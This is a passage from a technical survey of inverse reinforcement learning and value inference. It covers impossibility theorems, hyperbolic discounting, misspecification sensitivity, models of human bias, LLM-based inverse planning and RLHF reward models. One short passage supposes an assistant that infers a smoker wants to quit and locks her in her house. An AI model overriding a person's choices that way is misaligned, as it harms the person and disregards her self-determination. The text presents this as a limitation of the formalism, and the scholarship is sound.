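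This doesn't quite establish the conjecture. A reasonable pair is complex, but so is a person's behaviour, and the question is which takes longer to write down. If people act on desires that their habits and biases distort, the shortest program for their behaviour might work by representing those desires and distortions. The absurd pairs would then contain the reasonable pair and be slightly longer than it. Nobody has found such a program so far, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because nobody has a complete program for human behaviour of any kind.

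Reversing the signs causes trouble even if this objection is right. Adding a few symbols turns any planner and reward function into their opposites, as in the top two rows of the table. Which version is shorter depends on the programming language, and a rule that maximises a reward is no simpler than one that minimises a penalty. So a preference for simplicity gives no good reason to think the smoker wants to quit rather than to smoke.

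Other measures of simplicity do not help much. Armstrong and Mindermann considered penalising slow programs, but a planner that ignores rewards runs about as fast as the behaviour it produces. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the absurd pairs in the table but still allow mixtures, such as a person who is indifferent in half of all situations and perfectly rational in the rest.

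Scientists rely on simplicity successfully elsewhere, but mostly to predict what will happen. *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, a later post on the AI Alignment Forum, explains that people attribute preferences in order to satisfy them. An observer with the complete table of the smoker's behaviour could predict everything she does, but still wouldn't know whether hiding her cigarettes would satisfy her preferences.

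### What extra assumptions can do

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake. These normative assumptions cannot be derived from observing behaviour. People evidently share some of them, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

One of their examples is a contestant at a spelling bee who gets "normative" wrong, swears, blushes and looks at the floor. An observer who assumed that embarrassment is a sign of failing to get what one wanted would favour the explanation that the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly. Simplicity is useful again here, because assuming that most embarrassment has a similar meaning is simpler than interpreting each case separately. But a system that treated embarrassment as bad in itself might try to prevent contestants from noticing their mistakes.

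Asking people what they want does not by itself separate their preferences from their biases, because speech is also behaviour. If the smoker says that she wishes she could quit, the complete table already includes her answer, and a planner that makes her say the opposite of what she wants fits that table equally well. To use her answer, the observer has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants. This modest assumption would be enough to choose between the top two rows of the table, but it is less reliable for questions on which people have no settled view. The published version cites research in which people assessed their own values differently when the order of survey questions changed, and in which they reversed their view of which gamble it was rational to choose after hearing an argument.

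Knowledge of psychology can also help, by showing how a person reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, which beats anything Bob could have except four tens. Four tens are unlikely given the cards, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so the better hand will take the money. In this hand, two opposite motives could explain her call. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be relying on his confidence.

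If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. But the observer would need to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that. Finding the equivalent in a human brain is much harder, and there may be no clear boundary between wanting and planning. Psychology can narrow down the plausible planners, but someone still has to decide which of the processes it uncovers should count as the person's values.

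The Oxford researchers considered only a few planners. Armstrong and Mindermann count six in the restaurant scenarios. None of the six is anti-rational, so they are not surprised that the inference works. They say this is not a criticism, because some assumption is unavoidable.

The most important assumption is that α in the softmax rule is never negative. If α could be negative, an agent could be more likely to choose actions with lower expected utility. Reversing the sign of α and of every utility would then leave α × EU unchanged for every action at every delay, so all choice probabilities would stay the same, including those of the simulated later selves. We could not tell a café lover from someone who hates the café and reliably does what they like least by observing their choices. The restriction on α rules out the second person before any data are considered.

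Almost everyone would accept that restriction. Counting undiscounted utilities as the agent's true preferences is more open to dispute, since some economists refuse to call present focus a mistake. Within these limits, we can use the models to learn a great deal from behaviour, and the theorem gives no reason to distrust the donut calculations. But the conclusions hold only if a person's actual planner is on the list, or close to one that is.

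Even an observer with the right pair would need further assumptions before acting on it. If a person makes mistakes, an AI system that maximises their reward function can always do better by taking over their choices. For example, an assistant that correctly infers that the smoker wants to quit might lock her in the house. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism does not yet capture self-determination, so nothing in it prevents this.

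### Ninety-nine days of boring work

A list of planners that omits the true one is misspecified. Steinhardt and Evans describe three ways this can lead to wrong conclusions about values, none of which requires an unusual planner.

The observer may be wrong about the agent's actions. If the observer thinks someone can do something that they can't, that person will seem to prefer not doing it. It can also be unclear what counts as an action. Suppose someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. An algorithm that labels this as a choice relies on a disputed assumption about how reflexes relate to values, and it cannot test that assumption because it never observes the pilot's mental processes.

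The observer may also be wrong about the agent's information. A person who takes an ineffective drug may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects. Someone who keeps forgetting their password and resetting it could look like someone who enjoys resetting passwords.

Long-term plans cause the third problem. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that represents the plan perfectly will predict all 100, but one that gets a few small details of the plan wrong could be less than 99 per cent accurate. An algorithm that selects models by accuracy would then choose the first model, which has the wrong values.

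The same can happen when models give probabilities and are penalised more for confident errors. Suppose the "enjoys boredom" model gives a 99 per cent chance of boring work every day. It scores very badly on day 100, but its total score is still slightly better than that of a model that has the right goal and gives each day's actual behaviour a probability of 94 per cent. At 95 per cent, the model with the right goal scores better. Its probabilities could easily be too low for that, for example if it predicts more days off than the person takes.

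Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour contains more clues. A student working towards an exam will study differently from someone who reads textbooks for fun, so understanding the goal should improve many small predictions. They reply with an example from language modelling. Linguists describe sentences as trees of nested phrases, yet programs built on that structure predicted the next word worse than programs that treated text as a simple sequence. Including a real underlying structure therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions. We can't tell from this example how often goals would fail to help, because that depends on the data.

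Much of the available data is poorly suited to inferring preferences. Internet companies have short records of many people, but recognizing a long-term plan requires a long record of one person. A website might record that a student reads course notes every evening, but not the exam or the job that followed.

An observer can expose the mistake by arranging or waiting for a new situation. If a shortcut to the goal appears on day 50, the person will take it, while the "enjoys boredom" model predicts that they will carry on as before. But this test does not always work. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker called Bob who would go on smoking even if a completely effective treatment were available, perhaps because he denies the health effects or is convinced he would relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour correctly across a wide range of situations, but they think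 it may still be false.

They mention one possible solution, relying on the choices people make after long reflection, expert advice or a trial period. This is another normative assumption, and a fairly attractive one. It also turns the problem back into one of prediction, though we would now have to predict behaviour that Bob may never show.

### Two people at the gym

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied what behaviour reveals about a hyperbolic discounter when the observer knows the planner. They assume that the observer knows the environment, the discount function, the noise level and whether the agent is Naive or Sophisticated, and has unlimited data on its choices. They also assume that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, because hyperbolic weights (1, 1/2, 1/3 and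 so on) add up to infinity, so an endless supply of rewards would have no finite value.

In the paper's example, a person can buy a gym membership or go home. A person who buys it can then exercise or go home, and exercise brings benefits one step later. With *k* = 1, a Naive agent who dislikes exercise but values its benefits may buy the membership and never use it.

The first column of rewards below comes from Skalse and Abate. The second is a different set that produces the same Naive behaviour.

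| | Wants to be fit | Likes having a membership |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Benefits of exercise | 30 | 0 |
| Going home | 0 | 0 |

At the gym, the person who wants to be fit values exercise at −16 + 30/2 = −1. The person who likes having a membership also values exercise at −1, so both would rather go home. At the start, the person who wants to be fit expects to exercise and values the membership at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. The other expects to go home but also values the membership at 1, because they like having it. Agents in Skalse and Abate's model do not anticipate the noise in their own choices, so these values determine every choice probability. With α = 1, both people buy the membership 73 per cent of the time and, once they have it, exercise 27 per cent of the time.

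No amount of data from this gym would distinguish the two people, but they need opposite kinds of help. Without discounting, exercise has a total value of 14 to the person who wants to be fit and −1 to the other, so a personal trainer would benefit the first and annoy the second.

Skalse and Abate prove that this is a general problem. In almost any environment where an agent's choices affect where it ends up, and for any true reward function, some other reward function produces exactly the same behaviour in the observed agent but different behaviour in an agent that discounts differently. The theorem requires that the two discount functions give the next step different weights relative to the present one, which is always true when one agent discounts hyperbolically and the other doesn't discount at all. A related theorem covers discount functions that differ only at longer delays, but it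 guarantees the problem only in some environments. It applies to agents that look a fixed number of steps ahead, like the textbook's Reward-myopic agent.

Evans and colleagues wanted to infer a hyperbolic discounter's undiscounted preferences. These theorems show that behaviour in one environment is generally not enough to do this, even when *k* is known. The researchers' restaurant examples avoid much of the difficulty by assuming that only restaurants have positive utility, so the model has no equivalent of a person who likes owning a gym membership for its own sake. This assumption is reasonable for a walk to lunch, but harder to justify for someone's life as a whole.

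More varied observations can also help when the planner is known. Suppose a clinic offered the benefits of exercise without the effort. A person who wants to be fit would be eager to get those benefits, while a person who likes having a gym membership would not care. Skalse and Abate's theorems cover one environment at a time, so they do not rule out learning from such comparisons. They leave more room for learning preferences than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, where observing a new situation need not help because the planner is unknown.

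In practice an observer would also have to estimate the discount function. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), also by Skalse and Abate, covers the more usual case of exponential discounting. It finds that for a very wide class of models, any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a reward function that is far from correct. The same holds for errors in the observed behaviour or in the model of the environment.

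For example, suppose an agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. A bonus of 99 for entering a room and a penalty of 100 for leaving it a step later cancel out, so they don't affect its behaviour. An observer who thinks the factor is 0.98 will value the penalty at only 98 and think the agent gains 1 from the visit. If the bonus is 9,900 and the penalty 10,000, the observer will think it gains 100. With large enough bonuses and penalties, any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a large error about rewards.

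Few people have huge hidden rewards that happen to cancel, so these worst cases may be rare. Bounds on the possible utilities, such as those in the Oxford models, also limit the error. The results still rule out a general guarantee that a nearly correct model will give nearly correct values. An earlier paper in the same line of work, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), describes the Oxford models as an attempt to reduce misspecification by adding detail by hand, and considers how much misspecification must be removed. The later results show that, for the discount factor, only removing all of it is safe in general.

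### Agents that are still learning

People's choices also change as they find out what they like. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied an observer who sees such a learner's actions but not its rewards. What the observer can infer depends on how the learner improves.

The first case is a "no-regret" learner. Regret is how much less reward the learner has received than it would have by always choosing the best option, and a no-regret learner's average regret per step shrinks towards zero. The observer can then simply assume that whatever the learner did last is best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, acting on this assumption loses at most 1 more in total than the learner's own regret. Suppose a film viewer's early mistakes lost 20 units of reward over 400 films. An assistant that always recommended the genre the viewer had just watched would lose at most 21, or about 0.05 per film.

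This guarantee covers only the best option. Suppose the viewer watches nothing but thrillers from the start. They may love thrillers and hate everything else, or they may like all genres equally. Neither viewer has any regret and they behave identically, so no algorithm can tell them apart. An assistant therefore couldn't predict whether the viewer would like another genre when no thrillers were available. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this kind of case to prove that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of a no-regret learner's whole reward function, however long it observes the learner.

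A learner that keeps making softmax errors reveals more, because it chooses better options more often than worse ones. Suppose α = 1 and a viewer eventually watches thrillers 60 per cent of the time, comedies 30 per cent and documentaries 10 per cent. The logarithms of the ratios between these percentages show that the viewer values thrillers about 0.7 more than comedies, and comedies about 1.1 more than documentaries. Early choices distort the percentages, but less so as the viewer's own estimates improve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if those estimates improve fast enough, the observer's average error also shrinks towards zero, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of choices.

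The observer must know α, and the learner must have tried every option at least once. The guarantee is also weaker when some options are rare, because a few more or fewer choices of them can change the estimate a lot. For softmax learners, the paper conjectures but does not prove two further guarantees, one on predicting the learner's eventual choice probabilities and one on finding its best option.

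Both kinds of learner end up favouring what is best for them, so the models allow for initial ignorance but not for a lasting bias. Neither model covers the regretful smoker. If she prefers abstaining by one unit and smokes every day, she loses one unit a day, so her average loss never shrinks. An observer who assumed she was a no-regret learner would conclude that smoking was her best option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave learners with more human-like limits to future work.

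## Later experiments with learned, mistaken and richer models of human error

Any observer has to assume something about how people plan, and Evans and colleagues used a short list of planners they had written themselves. Later researchers tried to rely on weaker assumptions, and measured how much harm a wrong assumption does. They mostly observed simulated people, whose true rewards they knew, so they could check the answers.

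### Learning the bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, train a neural network to model how people plan. The network takes a map and a set of rewards and gives the probability of each move. It imitates value iteration, an algorithm that finds good routes by repeatedly updating the value of each square from the values of its neighbours. The network's weights control these updates, so different weights can reproduce different biases. The network is differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a small change in any weight or reward would alter the predicted moves. The computer can then adjust the weights to fit observed moves when the rewards are known, or adjust the rewards when the weights are known.

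To get around the impossibility theorem, Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. Because someone could still be anti-rational in all of them, they tried adding each of two further assumptions. The first is that the observer knows what the person wants in some tasks. A neural network learns how the person plans from those tasks, and is then held fixed while the rewards in the other tasks are inferred. The second is that the person plans nearly optimally. The network is first trained to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted together with the rewards until they fit the person's behaviour.

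The demonstrators were simulated agents moving around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which held rewards or penalties. Some planned optimally, and the others were Naive, Sophisticated, myopic, overconfident (expecting too few slips) or underconfident. Each of the six kinds was tested with and without softmax noise. For comparison, Shah and colleagues also trained the same network to assume optimal planning or softmax choice, whatever the demonstrator was like. They then let an optimal planner act on the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward it collected. The table gives the average results in per cent.

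| Method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal planning | 87 | 47 |
| Network that assumes softmax choice | 75 | 85 |
| Network that learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 |
| Network that starts near-optimal and adjusts | 87 | 86 |
| Exact planner that assumes optimal planning | 96 | 48 |

Learning the planner was the safer choice for an observer who did not know whether to expect noise. An observer who did know would have gained nothing from learning the planner on the noiseless demonstrators, and at most seven percentage points on the noisy ones. Nearly all of that gain came from the hyperbolic discounters. With known rewards, the network scored over 98 per cent on both the noisy Naive and the noisy Sophisticated agent, compared with 77 and 75 per cent for the softmax assumption. On the other four noisy demonstrators,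 both approaches averaged 89 per cent. On the noiseless overconfident agent, learning did worse than assuming optimal planning, with the known-rewards method scoring 82 per cent against 87.5.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a neural network as the planner is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their noiseless results support this, since an exact planner with a slightly wrong assumption beat every network. The same planner did badly with noisy demonstrators, but a fair comparison there would use an exact planner that allows for noise, and they do not report one.

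The known-rewards method also needed 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards to interpret 1,000 others, and researchers rarely know what real people want that precisely. In a podcast interview with Shah, Filan (2020), a co-author of the Oxford textbook, suggested that researchers could come closer by paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets double the chance of winning, so they should be worth exactly twice as much as one, whereas $200 may not be worth twice as much as $100.

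When Shah and colleagues left out the near-optimal starting point and trained the planner and the rewards together from scratch, an optimal planner using the inferred rewards collected only 2.6 per cent of the maximum. The figure was the same for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the planner learned to fit the behaviour while the rewards hardly changed. Yet this version correctly predicted 72 per cent of an optimal agent's moves in new mazes, compared with 64 per cent for the version with the near-optimal start and 26 per cent for the exact planner. The exact planner inferred the best rewards despite its poor predictions, and choosing a method by predictive accuracy would have selected the one that inferred the worst.

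Shah told Filan that learning the biases had "only helped a little bit", and that knowing half the reward functions had helped surprisingly little. By then Shah mostly accepted the case for the softmax rule, because a usable model mainly has to give every action some probability and better actions a higher probability. Shah still expected AI systems to need to allow for human bias to some extent, but was not convinced that this paper would matter for aligning very capable systems.

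### What a wrong model costs

If every model of a person is somewhat wrong, it matters that small errors in the model can cause large errors about preferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved this for continuous actions, like the angle of a steering wheel, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For any model and any set of recorded actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the largest possible value.

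Their example resembles a person picking numbers between 0 and 1. The model predicts that people who like high numbers will pick high ones. The observer sees a single choice, say 0.7316, and infers that the person likes fairly high numbers. But this person loves low numbers and also has a strange fixation on a very narrow interval around 0.7316. The person would hardly ever pick a number in that interval, so the model describes their behaviour very well overall and fails only at the number the observer happened to record.

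Hong and colleagues regard such people as contrived, and they also prove a milder result. Write θ* for the true reward parameters and θ̃ for the inferred ones. Then, on average over possible sets of data:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the model's, averaged over the situations the person encounters. It is zero when the two agree. The constant *c* measures how sharply the fit to behaviour worsens as the reward parameters move away from their best values. The bound applies to the squared error, so a researcher has to cut D to a quarter to halve the guaranteed distance from the truth.

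The proof requires *c* to be above zero for both the model and the person. Roughly, raising the reward for chocolate must never make someone switch from chocolate to vanilla. Hong and colleagues also assume that unlimited data would identify one true reward function. These conditions exclude the hidden bonuses and penalties that Skalse and Abate used to show that any error in the discount factor can be disastrous. Those bonuses and penalties cancel out and leave behaviour unchanged, so adding them to the reward does not worsen the fit, and *c* is zero. Both results are therefore correct, and which one applies to a real person depends on how many of their values do not affect their behaviour.

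The bound can also be very loose. For someone with a discount factor of γ* whom the model credits with γ̃, Hong and colleagues prove that D is at most

2 · |A| · R · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions and R the largest reward. With four actions, rewards up to 1, a true factor of 0.9 and an assumed factor of 0.99, this comes to 720. A model that picked among the four actions at random would have a divergence of at most 1.4 from anybody, so a limit of 720 guarantees nothing useful.

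The experiments are more encouraging. In three small grid worlds, a simulated agent could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal of unknown value. Hong and colleagues made the agent increasingly short-sighted or increasingly confident that it wouldn't slip, while the observer kept assuming softmax choice. The error in the inferred value grew gradually as the agent diverged from that assumption. The error also grew gradually in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, when the simulated player misjudged the engine's power or was still learning.

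They also collected Lunar Lander games from ten real people, who often crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the pooled games, treated it as the true human, and moved the observer's model towards it step by step from near-optimal play. The inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate. This was an easy test because the observer had to infer only one number and its model moved straight towards the true model of the human, which a researcher cannot arrange without already having that model.

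### Getting the amount of noise right

The simplest correction is to keep the softmax rule and estimate α instead of guessing it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) note in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that researchers often leave α at 1 for every kind of feedback, though steering a robot well is much harder than saying which of two routes is better. They studied feedback from demonstrations, comparisons, and stopping a robot partway along its route. To estimate α, they asked the person to act on four known reward functions and collected five responses for each.

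Overestimating α does more damage than underestimating it. Suppose someone prefers A to B by one unit but picks B by mistake. This slip favours the opposite preference by 2.7 to 1 if α = 1, and by 148 to 1 if α = 5. If the person never errs, the true reward function remains among the best explanations however low α is, and the observer is only less confident than it could be. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring towards a low estimate.

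Estimating α could help even when the errors were not random. In one simulation, the demonstrator was short-sighted and gave too much weight to the most intense moment of an experience. Regret was scaled so that 0 means acting perfectly on the demonstrator's behalf and 1 means doing no better than chance. Leaving α at 1 gave a regret of 0.37, estimating it gave 0.11, and knowing the exact biases gave 0.05. The margins of error were around 0.1, so the difference between the last two could be noise. In other cases the gap between estimating α and knowing the bias was often large, and for over-optimistic demonstrators estimating α did not help.

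Estimating α would not reveal what the regretful smoker wants. If researchers knew from other decisions that she regularly acts against her own preferences, the best-fitting α would be 0. An observer using that value would learn nothing about her preferences from her smoking, though this is still better than favouring the wrong answer at odds of ten trillion to one.

The estimate also affects which kind of feedback a robot should ask for. Demonstrations are more informative when people are precise, but comparisons are more informative when people are very noisy. A noisy demonstrator can take any of many uninformative routes, while a well-chosen comparison limits the person to two informative options.

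Ghosal and colleagues tested this on seven real people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made the controls for demonstrations slippery. Estimating α improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The improvement was especially large when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request. The sample was very small, and the participants were acting on reward functions the researchers had given them, not on their own preferences. The framework is still in use. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats all six of its kinds of feedback, from ratings to corrections, as choices that people make to maximise a reward.

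### When a known bias helps

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that a biased person's preferences can be easier to infer than a rational person's if the observer knows the bias. This is because a rational person may act the same way under many different preferences. The paper tested only simulated people. In one of its grid worlds, a large reward lies beyond a hole in the ice and a smaller one lies nearby. A rational agent walks round to the large reward whether the small one is worth 1 or nothing, so an observer can't tell which from its route. An agent that can plan only five steps ahead heads for the small reward if it is worth 1 and ignores it otherwise.

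Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver merging into traffic. The driver had one of four possible sets of preferences, which differed in how much speed mattered. The table shows how much an observer who knew the driver's planning horizon learned from the manoeuvre. A value of 1.386 (the natural logarithm of 4) would mean that the observer knew the preferences with certainty.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Information gained about the driver's preferences |
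|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 0.004 |

With a horizon of seven steps, every driver merged between the same two cars, and the observer learned almost nothing. With a horizon of three or five, drivers who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake. At three steps, the observer gained about as much information as the answer to one yes-or-no question would give.

The effect also appeared outside driving. Chan and colleagues generated 20 random environments with 64 possible reward functions and tried eight kinds of bias at various strengths. For seven of the eight, the observer learned more from an agent with the bias at some strength than from a perfectly rational agent. The exception was a bias that distorts how the agent values gains and losses. Softmax noise was one of the seven, because how often a noisy agent chooses the worse option shows how much it cares about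 the difference between the options.

When the observer did not know the bias and assumed softmax choice with α = 10, it often ended up with worse beliefs about the rewards than it had before seeing any behaviour. Shah and colleagues had found smaller losses from wrong assumptions, and the difference probably comes partly from the scoring. In their grids, the observer mostly needed only to find the best square. Chan and colleagues scored the probability that the observer gave to the true rewards, which gives confident mistakes a very low score. An α of 10 also makes the observer confident. The results of Ghosal and colleagues suggest that a lower α would have done less harm, though nobody ran that comparison here.

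An observer that knew the kind of bias but not its strength often did better than one that assumed softmax errors, and so did an observer that confused two forms of short-sightedness, a fixed horizon and a steep discount rate. This supports the approach of Evans and colleagues, who specified a few kinds of error and left their strength to be inferred. It gives weaker support to their treatment of temptation, because Chan and colleagues represented hyperbolic discounting with a single planning rule that did not separate Naive from Sophisticated agents, and Hong and Ghosal's short-sighted agents had a lower discount factor, which does not cause preference reversals.

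### False beliefs about how things work

The ignorant agents of Evans and colleagues were wrong about facts such as whether a shop was open. People can also be wrong about what their own actions do. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) cites research showing that people underestimate inertia when they judge how a thrown object will move. Someone who underestimates inertia may steer badly because they are doing what would work if their belief were true.

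Their algorithm infers a person's beliefs about physics from their actions on tasks with known goals. It assumes softmax choice and adjusts an imagined set of physical laws until the person's actions would have been good ones under those laws. A single task is not enough, because a belief that every action leads straight to the goal could explain anything the person did. Several tasks with different goals rule this out. Another safeguard is to assume that the person believes each action has the effect that some available action really has, as when someone mixes up two buttons. The method could in principle work without known goals, but Reddy and colleagues found that the beliefs were then usually too difficult to learn.

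In simulations, standard IRL inferred the wrong rewards from misinformed agents, but the same algorithm inferred accurate ones once it used the learned beliefs. Reddy and colleagues then had 12 people play Lunar Lander. The physics the researchers inferred explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. They used the inferred physics in a program that helped the players. When someone pressed a button, the program worked out where that person expected the craft to go and chose the action that would take it there.

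This is one of the few demonstrations that modelling a real person's errors can lead to useful help. It worked largely because the goal was known. The three studies had only 29 participants in total (12 in Reddy's, 10 in Hong's and 7 in Ghosal's), and the researchers set the task in each. None tested whether an algorithm could discover something a participant personally valued.

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, inferred rewards and beliefs together from people's ratings of a robot, without known goals. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner gets stuck on hardwood floors. An owner who doesn't know this may give it a low rating for skipping the living room, and a system that assumes the owner is well informed will draw the wrong conclusion about what kind of cleaning the owner likes.

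In this model, a person plans what the robot should do, based on what the person wants and believes about the robot, and then rates the robot by how closely it follows that plan. The expected rating is the maximum rating times the geometric mean of the probabilities that the plan gives to the robot's actions. For example, if the robot takes two actions to which the plan gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the geometric mean is 0.6, so the expected rating is 6 out of 10.

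Gong and Zhang tried the method on simulated raters who judged a robot's moves in a grid of 49 squares. Some raters had "up" and "down" the wrong way round, so one who wanted the robot at the top would approve when it chose "down". A method that assumes correct beliefs would infer that this rater wanted the robot at the bottom. With four actions in each square, Gong and Zhang's method has to infer 196 beliefs as well as the rewards. A mistaken rater's responses also look much like those of a well-informed person who does want the robot at the bottom, so the answer must depend a good deal on which beliefs the observer considers plausible in advance. Gong and Zhang report that their method recovered the true rewards better than the alternatives, both in the simulation and in a study with real users, whom they misled about a coffee-carrying robot's abilities by changing its appearance.

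### Planners that stop early

Chess beginners rarely miss a free piece, but they regularly miss a trap four moves deep. The softmax rule doesn't capture this pattern, because it models a beginner as a grandmaster who sometimes plays the wrong move by accident.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) models each agent as having a limited budget of computation. The agent plans with an algorithm that improves its answer step by step, and the budget determines when it stops. The observer infers the budget together with the goal, much as the textbook's observer infers how far ahead a myopic agent looks. The model was tested on inferring a traveller's destination from a route, working out what people mean by what they say, and predicting moves in human chess games. It matched or beat softmax models in all three. The inferred budgets also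 rose and fell with the skill of the players and the difficulty of the task, so they appear to measure something real.

The utterances and the chess games came from real people, so they are stronger evidence about human error than most of the simulations. However, the chess games provide little evidence about preferences, because both players want to win and the model only has to explain how well they pursue that known goal.

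*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) uses the Gen language to infer the goals of agents who alternate between limited search and acting. Suppose someone on the way to a café turns into a dead end, walks to the wall and comes back. The softmax rule treats each step towards the wall as evidence that the café is not the goal. If the observer assumes limited search instead, the café can remain the likely goal, because a person who wanted to go there could easily have entered the dead end before thinking far enough ahead.

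The method is also more practical than enumerating every possible agent on a grid. The observer keeps a collection of hypothetical agents, each with a goal and a partial plan, and extends a plan only when a new observation requires it. The method can use standard planning software and a standard language for describing problems, so researchers do not have to build a new planner for each environment. It is this widely applicable because it only infers which of several goals someone is pursuing, which is easier than estimating how much they value each one. A person who gives in to temptation, however, has two goals at different times.

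### Language models in place of planners

Recent systems use language models for the parts of inverse planning that researchers used to write by hand. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) returns to the familiar problem of an agent choosing between restaurants that may be closed. A language model proposes preferences the agent might have and predicts what an agent with each preference would do. The system then updates the probability of each preference as the agent moves. In a second study, the researchers gave every method the same list of possible preferences and compared the full system with simpler uses of language models and with an exact Bayesian calculation.

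Robots can use the same idea. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot and a person build something together, but only the person knows the target. For each possible target, one call to a language model predicts what the person would do, and another rates how well the prediction fits what the person actually did. The robot uses the resulting probability for each target to plan and to decide what to say.

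This could remove much of the work that limited the Oxford models to small street maps. *Who Knows What* (2026) reports that a system called AutoToM even chooses which mental states to model for a given question. In principle, such a system could add a discount constant when one was needed to explain someone's behaviour.

The recent models represent false beliefs much more often than time inconsistency. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) lets an agent be wrong about the state of the world and then applies the softmax rule to the cost of the best plan. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) has a similar structure and a single ordinary discount factor. It uses a language model to estimate how likely each action is.

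A language model that supplies these probabilities also supplies an implicit theory of human error. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o predicted choices between gambles as if people nearly always chose the one with the highest average payoff. An inverse planner built on such a model would probably treat the walk that ended at the donut shop as evidence that the person preferred donuts. Newer models may predict more human-like behaviour, and researchers could test this by giving them the choices of people with known biases.

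*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) drops the planner. A language model writes many short programs that might describe what someone is doing, and Bayesian inference weights them by how well they fit the person's actions. Each program predicts one action at every step. The method gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. With four actions and ε = 0.1, each step that one program predicts correctly and another gets wrong multiplies the odds in favor of the first by 27, so a few steps can be enough to single out one program.

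Such a program can capture habits that no goal explains well. It could be as simple as "take the short road and enter the first shop that smells of sugar". This rule might predict a Naive agent's walk perfectly, but it would not include the fact that the agent set out for the café.

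## Why reward models trained on human comparisons took another route

The usual way to teach AI systems what people want is to ask people which of two outputs is better, not to use any of these models of human error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this could work with large neural networks, a year after Evans presented the main Oxford paper.

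### Learning from pairs of clips

One task was to make a simulated one-legged robot do backflips. Writing a formula that rewards a good backflip is hard, and so is demonstrating one by operating the robot's joints, but most people can recognise a good backflip when they see it. So people watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which clip they preferred. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict their answers. A second network, the policy, controlled the robot and learned to move it in ways that the reward model scored highly.

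The reward model scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores. If the totals for clips A and B are r(A) and r(B), it predicts the rater's answer by this rule:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

This is the softmax rule for two options with α = 1. Softmax gives A a probability of exp(r(A))/(exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))), and dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives the formula above. If the totals are 2 and 1, the predicted chance that the rater prefers A is 73 per cent, the same as for the agent choosing between options with those values. The network does not need to estimate α, because it can scale its rewards to fit how consistent the raters are.

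Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' answers more probable. If a rater prefers A to B, A's reward goes up and B's goes down, and the change is larger if the network had given B the higher reward.

Christiano and colleagues added one assumption to the softmax rule, a 10 per cent chance that the rater answers at random, because people sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the answer is. Under plain softmax, a rater who sees a difference of 10 between two clips would choose the worse one about once in 22,000 comparisons. With the change, the error rate never falls below 5 per cent, so one answer can never shift the odds between two reward functions by more than 19 to 1. This limits the damage from a slip but does little about a mistake that raters make every time, because thirty such answers together still outweigh almost any other evidence.

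Evans and colleagues also used the softmax rule, but they had warned against using it to account for every error, as the reward model does.

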